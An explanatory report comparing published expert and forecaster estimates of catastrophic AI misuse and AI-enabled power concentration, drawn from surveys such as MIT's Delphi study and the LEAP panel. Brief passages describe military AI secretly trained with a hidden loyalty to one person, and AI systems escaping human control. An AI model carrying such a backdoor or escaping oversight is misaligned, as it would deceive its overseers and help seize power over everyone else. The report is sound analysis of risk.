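# Published estimates of catastrophic AI misuse and AI-enabled power concentration

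## What is being estimated, and by whom?

Researchers, survey panels and forecasters have made numerical estimates of two risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), catastrophic misuse and extreme power concentration. Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm on a mass scale, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Extreme power concentration means a small group using AI to gain largely unchecked power over everyone else. In both cases the AI may work exactly as its operator intends, whereas the better-known worry is that AI systems will escape human control. The estimates vary widely, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they have answered different questions.

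### The two dangers

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, describes the usual misuse scenario in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He observes that people who want to release a plague rarely have the skill to do it. Someone with the skill probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. But a very capable AI system could coach an untrained, disturbed loner for weeks or months, helping him past mistakes, until he had a virologist's ability as well as the motive. Amodei takes seriously the objection that most such people lack the patience, or would not want a weapon that could infect them too, but he thinks this offers little protection once millions of people have had access for a few years. Estimating the probability of such an attack therefore requires guessing about human malice as well as about AI.

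Power concentration can happen without violence. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex's systems match human scientists at AI research. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under one classified council, where Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models forecast collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its merger partner could take over openly, but they already get the decisions they want.

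An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group or one person uses AI to seize control of a state, would be quicker. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If an army relied on AI systems secretly trained to obey one person, the plotters would need far fewer accomplices. Either route could end in lock-in, a political order so secure that it lasts indefinitely. Strikes would achieve little if the economy no longer depended on the strikers' labour, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death.

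Papers differ on whether AI-enabled power concentration counts as misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts the use of AI surveillance to concentrate power as one form of "malicious use". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) limits misuse to harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which excludes a developer's own attempt to gain power.

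### Why researchers weigh one against the other

Decisions about who can use the most powerful AI affect both risks. It takes only one attacker to cause a catastrophe, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so every additional person with access adds to the risk of misuse. Restricting access to a few vetted organisations reduces that risk, but it also gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else and leaves fewer outsiders able to notice or resist a seizure of power. Wider access may increase the risk of misuse while reducing that advantage and leaving more outsiders able to respond. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) already described this trade-off. It proposed central control of access to curb malicious users, but warned that this could increase the potential for malicious use within the controlling organisations. Some participants in the workshop behind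 that paper considered concentrated power the biggest threat.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. The proposal is intended in part to prevent a concentration of power inside the leading company. Patel would still let companies take time to add safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks before release.

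Nobody has shown whether restricting access to advanced AI would reduce the risk of misuse more than it would increase the risk of concentrated power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, compares a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) with several competing ones. A single project might make it harder for dangerous technology to spread and would concentrate power, but the size of both effects is uncertain. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear and leans against centralising because it would concentrate power. Restriction can also increase some misuse risks. In computer security, according to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), tight limits on access can leave poorly funded defenders exposed while rich organisations protect themselves with AI.

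Some measures avoid the choice. Better security inside AI companies makes it harder for a terrorist to steal a model and for an insider to plant a secret loyalty in one. Guarding the physical steps towards a bioweapon hinders attackers without restricting who may use AI, and the forum essay *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk* recommends it partly because it does not centralise power. 80,000 Hours adds that sharing AI capabilities more widely need not raise the risk of misuse if the safeguards on the models are good enough, but it is far from certain that they will be.

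Someone who expects companies to restrict access to their best models has a reason to give a low estimate for misuse and a high one for power concentration, while someone who expects open release has a reason to do the opposite. Few people who publish estimates state which they expect.

### Four kinds of published judgment

The simplest kind of estimate is a probability, such as a 3% chance that a defined event happens by a defined date. A conditional estimate is the probability of an event given that something else has happened, very often rapid AI progress. In a rating of concern, people choose a level, such as "a little" or "extreme". They may be extremely concerned about an event because they think it likely, because they think it would be disastrous, or both, and the rating does not show which. A priority ranking lists problems in the order they deserve attention. 80,000 Hours ranks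 problems by their scale, how few people work on them and how solvable they seem, so a fairly unlikely danger can come near the top because almost nobody is working on it.

None of these can substitute for another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher, Vera, considers two possible events before 2050: an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and an AI-enabled coup in a major country.

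| Question | Mass attack | Coup |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if AI progress is very fast | 5% | 10% |
| Probability if it is not | 4% | 0.5% |
| Overall probability | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Level of concern | extreme | extreme |
| Priority for new researchers | second | first |

Vera gives very fast progress a 20% chance. Her overall probability is the average of her two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each condition is:

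- Attack: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.2%
- Coup: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%

So Vera thinks the attack is more likely than the coup overall, but a reader who saw only her estimates conditional on fast progress would conclude that she thinks the coup is twice as likely. She rates the two as equally concerning, and she ranks the coup first because she believes too few people work on preventing one. These answers are consistent, and a reader could not work out any row of the table from her rating or her ranking.

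### Who answers, and how organisers sum up the answers

Four types of people supply most of the numbers. AI researchers know how the systems work and have a view on where they are heading, but few have studied epidemics or coups. Specialists in one hazard, such as virologists and biosecurity analysts, know what an attacker would have to do and where attempts tend to fail, but may know less about what AI will be able to do in ten years. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. They are practised at starting from how often similar events have happened, which helps less when there are none. Individual authors publish a number or a ranking with an argument that readers can check step by step, though each estimate is one person's opinion.

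Most surveys send out a questionnaire once and collect independent answers. A Delphi study runs over several rounds, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts. Forecasting panels often let their members debate too, usually in writing. Discussion can correct simple mistakes, such as misreading the question, but it can also draw people towards the group's view just because it is the group's view.

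The organisers then have to turn many answers into one. For ratings they usually report the share of people who chose the top levels. For probabilities they report a median or a mean, and with rare events the choice can matter more than anything else in the study. The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose that five people give the chance of some catastrophe as follows:

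0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 40%

The median of the five estimates is 1%. The mean is 8.9%, almost nine times as high, and four of the five people gave a number below it. If the most worried person had answered 10% instead of 40%, the mean would have dropped to 2.9% and the median would still have been 1%. When an event is rare, one very worried respondent can multiply the mean, but a very calm one can lower it only slightly because there is little room below 1%.

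Both figures are valid. The median describes the typical respondent. The mean is more useful to someone who thinks each of the five respondents is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 40% is serious. But when one survey reports a median and another reports a mean, the difference between their results may come entirely from the two formulas.

### By when, how bad, and how much it matters

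The horizon of an estimate is the period within which the event must happen. If a catastrophe had a constant 0.2% chance of occurring each year, its probability would be about 1% over five years and about 14% over 75 years, so two people who agreed about the danger could publish different numbers because they chose different horizons. With AI, hardly anyone expects the yearly chance to stay constant, so a reader cannot safely convert an estimate from one horizon to another.

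The severity threshold is the least amount of harm that counts as the event. For misuse, survey organisers can set it in deaths, such as a hundred thousand or a tenth of humanity. A higher threshold should always produce a lower probability, because every attack that passes it also passes the lower one. Power concentration has no natural unit like this. The category that covers it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could happen without anyone seizing power. 80,000 Hours has a far more extreme outcome in mind, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, and notes that even a successful takeover of one government might fall far short of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that an argument that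 it leads there has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A 4% chance of an attack that kills 2 million people gives an expected 80,000 deaths, while a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills 1 billion gives an expected 1 million. The pandemic is forty times less likely but has more than twelve times the expected harm. Someone can therefore think misuse is more likely and power concentration is the larger danger, or the reverse, without contradiction. The harm from power concentration is hard to quantify. A secure regime might kill many people or none, and much of the damage that 80,000 Hours describes is political, with almost everyone losing any say in how they live, possibly for good. How many deaths that equals is a moral question, and two people who agree on every probability may still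 answer it differently.

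## What do AI experts say when one survey covers both risks?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about both risks using the same scale, time horizon and policy assumptions. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. They gave power centralization, the study's nearest category to extreme power concentration, an 18% chance. Both figures are high, and the gap is small enough that a slightly different panel might have reversed it. The figures also take some work to interpret, because each category covers much more than catastrophic misuse or extreme power concentration, and "catastrophic" had several meanings at once.

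### The panel and its task

The organisers, who work mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a form where people could volunteer, and approached others through professional networks. The first two methods reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and most of the panel had both.

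The panellists were AI risk specialists, mostly from universities and other research organisations. Only nine reported working for a leading AI company and twelve for a government, and nearly four-fifths of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America. People who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may well worry about it more than their colleagues do, so the percentages may be too high. It is less clear why this would affect which of the two risks they rated higher.

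Experts gave probabilities only for the risks they said they knew about, so neither percentage comes from all 272 people. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 in power centralization. Anywhere from none to all of those 80 could have answered for both. The two percentages may therefore come largely from different people, and if the weapons specialists are more pessimistic than the power specialists, that alone would make the averages differ.

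The experts first answered in September 2025, with optional written reasons, and could revise their answers in two more rounds in October and November. In those rounds, the form was pre-filled with their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group behind much of the study, gives the wording of the main question. Experts had to judge "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a particular risk between 2025 and 2030, and they answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. Someone fairly relaxed about a risk might put 60 points on minor harm and 2 on catastrophic harm. The organisers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, of which these three matter most for comparing misuse with power concentration:

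| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
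| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Democratic breakdown and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

When a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by its most severe harm. A cyberattack that killed 50 people and cost $200 billion would count as catastrophic, although the deaths alone would make it only substantial.

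Each expert did the exercise for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### How the two risks came out

On every measure the experts put weapons and cyberattacks slightly ahead:

| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
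|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming expertise | 84 | 80 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 95% confidence interval for that average | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Chance with pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Mean severity, on the scale from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Share of all experts naming it a top-three concern | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The organisers calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many random samples from the panel, allowing the same person to be picked more than once, and calculates the average of each. The intervals show how much the average might have differed with similar respondents, not how far the whole profession might be from the truth.

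The two intervals overlap almost entirely. If the two groups of experts were separate samples, a rough calculation from the published intervals gives an interval for the 3-point gap that runs from about 6 points higher for power centralization to about 12 points higher for weapons. The interval would be narrower if many of the same people answered about both risks and tended to worry about both or neither. Either way, a 3-point gap between groups of about 80 people is weak evidence that experts in general think one risk is more likely than the other.

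Mean severity separates them even less. It is a weighted average of the five levels, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* illustrates it with a risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding up the results gives:

0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

A difference of 0.02 on this scale is equivalent to every expert on weapons moving two of their 100 points up by one level. Averaging the published figures without the catastrophic level gives about 3.09 for weapons and 3.13 for power centralization. So weapons score slightly higher overall because of the catastrophic level, and the experts expected the lesser harms from the two risks to be about equally serious.

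Two risks with the same mean severity can differ greatly in expected harm, because the steps on the scale are equal but the dollar amounts behind them grow about a hundredfold from one level to the next. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3 and would cost at most $100 million. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, but its expected cost is at least $50 billion. In the study, competitive dynamics, the danger that rivals in an AI race release unsafe systems, ties with weapons at 3.49, but its chance of catastrophe is 16.6%, more than four percentage points lower than that of weapons.

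The top-three question is in one way a fairer comparison, because every expert could choose from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 73 of the 272 experts, and power centralization came second, chosen by 64. If the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen any given one, so both were roughly twice as popular as chance would predict. But the question was about concern over harm in general, and the answers did not always follow the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity.

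The experts also disagreed more than these averages show. They differed most over how many points to put on catastrophe, and the organisers set no threshold for consensus on severity. The organisers list power centralization among the risks on which people disagreed more, because, unlike cybercrime losses, it has no historical record to start from.

The estimates for these two risks were not far from those for the others. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They put dangerous capabilities, a category for AI systems whose abilities could cause mass harm, at 21.5% and false information at 12.8%. Either the experts expect a very bad five years or they have a broad idea of catastrophe, and the definitions suggest that the second is at least part of the explanation.

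### What the categories include

The weapons category covers using AI to build cyber weapons, to "develop new or enhance existing weapons", or to use weapons for mass harm. Its examples include malware, lethal autonomous weapons and biological agents. The organisers acknowledge that this groups a national autonomous weapons programme with a lone person using off-the-shelf AI tools. An army that uses AI-guided drones in a conventional war would also count. One expert, writing about dangerous capabilities, estimated that AI had already added between 1,000 and 100,000 casualties to the Russia-Ukraine war.

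The organisers published five comments under this heading. Most are about computer security, and none describes an attack that kills a million people. One expert noticed while testing companies' defences that AI tools were lowering the skill criminals needed and that sellers were packaging the tools as services. Another pointed out that attacks on charities can hurt people who are already in danger, as in 2022, when intruders reached the Red Cross's records on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. A third argued that models become more tempting to steal as they become more expensive to build, and that by 2030 AI agents might be able to break any digital defence that can be broken today.

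Biological attacks come up more often under dangerous capabilities, where one expert worried that AI would help untrained people make existing weapons and help specialists design new ones. The organisers tried to separate the two categories by putting a harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could as easily come from misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals or an accident. They concede that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. An expert whose main fear was an engineered pandemic could have recorded it under either heading or counted it twice.

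The definition of power centralization is broad in a different way. It begins with "concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", which could describe a dictatorship, but the stated result is an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A few companies earning most of the profits from AI would fit it, even if they obeyed the law and governments could still tax them.

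The experts seem to have read it that way. One noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, a leading index of American shares, had grown to 38% of the index and were now mainly AI companies, but acknowledged that this might be a bubble. Another thought that established companies could use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze out new AI laboratories, with losses of between $100 million and $10 billion. A third pointed to poorer countries falling behind because the resources for AI are in rich ones, and a fourth expected very rich AI companies to buy up land and housing and make them unaffordable.

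Only one of the five comments published under this heading comes close to describing the political danger. In it, an expert imagined three AI companies gathering a huge store of personal data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. None of the five mentions a coup or an army. The organisers chose the comments partly to represent views that several experts had expressed, so this omission is some evidence that the 18% is mainly about wealth and market power. It is far from proof, because five comments are a small selection and the experts did not have to explain every number.

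Parts of the political danger fall under categories other than power centralization. The category for disinformation and influence at scale covers AI-driven surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Loss of human agency covers people handing so many decisions to AI that they lose control of their lives. A respondent who expected a government to use AI to crush its opponents could have counted most of that danger under disinformation and influence, and left power centralization for questions of ownership.

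The organisers advise against adding the categories up, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect each other. Combining the two main figures, for weapons and power centralization, gives a 21% chance of at least one catastrophe if every catastrophe from power centralization were also a catastrophe from weapons, 39% if the two could never happen together, and about 35% if they were independent. They may not be independent, because a government that used AI weapons to seize control would be an example of both.

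### A million deaths, $100 billion or a lasting dictatorship

An expert who rated a harm as catastrophic could have had in mind more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or authoritarian lock-in. American government agencies typically value a life saved at more than $10 million. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the $100 billion threshold.

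Because experts had to use the highest level that applied, the financial threshold alone could determine their answer. It was also unclear whether the loss had to come from a single event. One expert on weapons and cyberattacks spread the $100 billion threshold over five years, to get $20 billion a year, and argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. By that measure, the catastrophe was already under way when the survey began. An expert thinking of a single devastating attack would have given a much lower figure.

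This could distort an average. Suppose that 15 of the 84 experts added up all cyber losses and gave catastrophe a 100% chance, while the other 69 considered a single enormous attack and gave it a 4% chance. The average would be 21%, which is far from every expert's estimate and not a valid estimate for either interpretation. The experts' actual answers were probably less divided, but their published reasons show that they did not all have the same kind of event in mind.

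The organisers knew the threshold was awkward. They had first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after testers pointed out that some risks already did more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, because a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic". One expert asked which level to choose for such a loss, and also objected to how losses were counted. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would total $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if AI had made society as a whole better off.

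That objection concerned a separate category, for inequality and unemployment, but it also matters for power centralization because that category's definition includes unfair distribution. An expert who expected AI to move $100 billion from one group of companies to another could reasonably call that a catastrophic financial loss, though the companies that gained the money would not.

The organisers also have doubts about the political threshold. They suggest that the harm from authoritarian lock-in might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million, and they suspect that some experts focused on money because it was easier to quantify. If lock-in is that much worse, an 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralization could involve far more expected harm than a 21% chance from weapons, provided that enough of the 18% was about lock-in. Misuse has the same problem, because level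 5 includes both a pandemic that kills two million people and one that kills a billion, and the experts did not report how they divided their points between such outcomes.

A successful AI-enabled coup might not reach level 5. In the column for democratic norms, authoritarian takeover is severe, the same level as an attack that kills 900,000 people. But in the column for privacy, a total surveillance state is catastrophic, so a coup would move up a level if its leaders went on to put everyone under surveillance. Two experts who expected the same coup could have classified it differently, depending on which column they used.

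The five-year horizon may also have made weapons look riskier relative to power concentration. A cyberattack or an epidemic can do its damage in weeks, but the gradual routes to extreme power concentration take longer. In the fictional account from 80,000 Hours, the executives of Apex AI cannot take over openly until 2035. Lock-in is also hard to judge within five years, because by September 2030 an expert might be able to see that a regime had taken power but would have to guess whether anyone could ever remove it.

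It is also uncertain how much of the harm would be due to AI. Slattery (2026), one of the organisers, announced the study in a forum post as *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. In a comment, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of each risk, with or without AI. If not, Grilo suggested, AI may simply have become associated with existing dangers because people are building it into everything. One of the experts had similarly asked, about a different risk, whether to count all the harm or only the part that would not have happened otherwise.

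The objection is strongest for cybercrime. Criminals were stealing large sums before they had AI, and many now use it as routinely as other people do. If an expert counted every loss from an attack that involved AI, the estimate would grow as AI spread, even if the total damage stayed the same. Power centralization has a similar problem, because large technology companies were gaining market share and some governments were becoming more authoritarian before AI could contribute much to either. The survey is therefore a better guide to how much harm experts expect in areas where people use AI than to how much harm AI will add.

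### What mitigation would achieve

With pragmatic mitigations in place, the experts' average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for power centralization. These are similar proportional reductions (43% and 39%), so the slightly larger drop in percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks (9, compared with 7) is weak evidence that misuse is easier to reduce. The experts expected a much larger proportional effect on competitive dynamics, where their average fell from 16.6% to 7%, a 58% reduction.

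The organisers offer three explanations for why the highest initial risk estimates mostly fell the most. Experts may think that those risks respond better to mitigation, or that work on them has already begun, or larger estimates may simply have more room to fall. The survey's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. The organisers also did not specify the mitigations, because they feared that a detailed list of policies or a spending figure would influence the answers. One expert may have pictured safety tests for new models, and another may have added an international treaty.

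The experts gave different reasons for thinking that each risk would remain after mitigation. On weapons, one said that cyberattacks by governments and other groups would always be part of life with AI. Another hoped that attackers and defenders would have equally good tools, but still expected some attacks to get through and do catastrophic damage. This expert compared them to earthquakes, which people in some regions expect and learn to rebuild after. Such losses would count as catastrophic on the study's scale even if the victims recovered fairly quickly.

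On power centralization, one expert argued that the companies developing AI are best placed to collect its rewards and can use them to strengthen their position, and that technical measures alone would do little to reverse this. Another noted that pragmatic mitigations mostly address safety and that competition law works slowly. A third, the one who cited the S&P 500, thought that undoing so much market concentration would take regulation on an unprecedented scale.

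The organisers see a common pattern in the comments on the risks that stayed above 10%: companies with more computing power can build better models, use those models to get further ahead, and turn their wealth into political influence, which may protect that wealth. The organisers also cite the argument that strikes, consumer choices and votes may become less effective as AI replaces people's work.

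MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for structural problems of this kind, and suggests adding competition policy and labour protections. This seems right for concentrated wealth but applies less clearly to an AI-enabled coup, where a hidden loyalty in a military system would be a technical fault that better testing might find. The published reasons are mostly about markets, so the fall from 18% to 11% probably reflects the experts' views on measures like competition policy more than their views on defences against a coup.

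### Two earlier surveys

Older surveys give even less basis for ranking the two risks. In 2021, three researchers sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. One of the five scenarios was misuse, three were about AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future, and none was specifically about power concentration.

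The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios", because some respondents put most of their probability on a single scenario. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents' median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

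These estimates are conditional, so 10% for misuse means a tenth of whatever risk the respondent sees from AI overall. Someone who thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely could give the same answer as someone who expected one. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so a respondent who became more worried about AI systems escaping control would have to lower the share for misuse or something else, even if misuse seemed as dangerous as before.

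Power concentration could count as an existential catastrophe under the organisers' definition, which included a future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A secure worldwide dictatorship could meet that description, but respondents had no obvious place to record it. Some may have called it misuse, since a dictator would be using AI deliberately to harm others, and some may have put it under "other scenarios". The 20% for "other scenarios" covers several further dangers described in the written comments, most of which had no public account at the time, so it should not be treated as an estimate for power concentration. The roughly 10% for misuse may also include some power concentration.

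*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, asked a much larger group about both risks. The respondents were researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and most do not specialise in risk. When asked how much concern various possible developments deserved, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

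Two risks can tie on any rating of concern even if respondents think their probabilities are very different. Authoritarian governments already use AI for surveillance, so a respondent could be almost certain about the second development, think an attack with an engineered virus unlikely, and still choose "extreme" for both. The combined figure also groups people who were substantially concerned with those who were extremely concerned.

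The authoritarian question also differs from extreme power concentration because its rulers are already in power and AI helps them keep it. A researcher might be very worried about that and still doubt that a company or faction could use AI to take over a democracy. The question about dangerous groups is closer to catastrophic misuse, but it does not specify a number of deaths or require the groups to use the tools they make. If the same people rated both developments, at least 46% must have been substantially or extremely concerned about both, because 73% were that concerned about each (73 + 73 − 100 = 46).

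## What do forecasting panels expect from AI harm and democratic backsliding?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecasts outcomes that people can later check, such as a number of deaths or a country's score on a published index, which avoids some of the confusion over what counts as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth survey. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity over the same period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040.

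None of these figures is an estimate of catastrophic misuse or extreme power concentration. The first two include accidents, and the outcome forecast in the third could happen without AI.

### The panel and its scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. At the launch its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. None of the four groups specialises in epidemics or coups, though some of the policy people may know about them. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to match the US population. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant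 of $1,071,000 over two years for the project, from a programme on the risks of advanced AI.

LEAP members give probabilities, dates or quantities and explain their reasoning in writing. The four expert groups gave similar forecasts in the first three waves, but individual experts differed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between people and about half from each person's own uncertainty. LEAP's headline results are medians, whereas the MIT study reported means.

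Members answered the Wave 9 questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and for many of them were asked to assume slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In LEAP's original description of rapid progress, AI compressed years of research into days or weeks and developed new cures for cancer on its own.

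The panel did not consider the rapid scenario the most likely. In the first waves, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose it in 2030 as the closest match to reality, a result that the institute at first misreported as a probability. In later forecasts from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition that covers only non-physical work. If that happens, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by that year.

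Two findings support giving rapid progress more weight than the panel did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public. LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before that survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. Progress can outpace the panel's forecasts without matching the rapid scenario, but these findings are a reason to take the results for that scenario more seriously.

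### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

Superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a 70% chance, higher than experts did, while the public gave it only 35%. In earlier waves the public had also expected less AI progress than experts, which may partly explain its lower estimate. The superforecasters' high estimate is understandable because fifty deaths over 24 years is a low threshold. Someone who starts from how often power grids fail or transport systems crash could easily expect AI to cause one such disaster.

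The event could come well before 2050. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. For experts, this implies an overall probability of roughly 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), though multiplying two medians gives only an approximation.

That 16% covers every kind of AI-driven disaster above the threshold. The MIT panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone, on a scale where 50 deaths would be only "substantial". Part of the difference comes from comparing a median with a mean. LEAP also asked about an event, whereas at least one MIT respondent added up losses over several years. Even so, the two panels very likely had different expectations about the future.

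According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected the smaller event to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Deliberate weaponization of AI was in a second tier, alongside transport accidents. Most of the event's probability comes from things other than what people usually mean by misuse, though the categories overlap. A criminal gang that uses AI to shut down hospitals is misusing it, but a forecaster would probably have recorded that as a cyberattack. A faulty control system that blacks out a city during a heatwave would also count towards the 62%, even though nobody intended harm.

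The larger catastrophe would have to kill over a tenth of humanity within five years, which means more than 800 million people at today's population. The middle row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the other two rows come from the summary of Wave 9.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
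|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the probability roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, but the starting probability is so small that few people can have a firm view of it.

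An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would fall between the two thresholds, counting towards the 62% but not the 2%. The two figures therefore suggest only that the chance of an AI-driven event that kills a million people by 2050 is between 2% and 62%, and that range covers accidents and AI systems that escape human control as well as misuse.

It is also unclear how much misuse counts toward the estimates for the larger catastrophe. The institute calls the event "AI-related" in some places and "directly caused by AI" in others. An engineered plague whose makers took advice from a chatbot fits the first description better than the second, so a forecaster who required AI to be the direct cause could have thought such a plague quite likely and still given a low probability.

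In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. The institute divided each forecaster's probability of an AI-related catastrophe this century by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% with rapid AI progress and about 30% with slow progress. Forecasters with high shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial risks in their own right. Grilo raised much the same issue about the MIT study.

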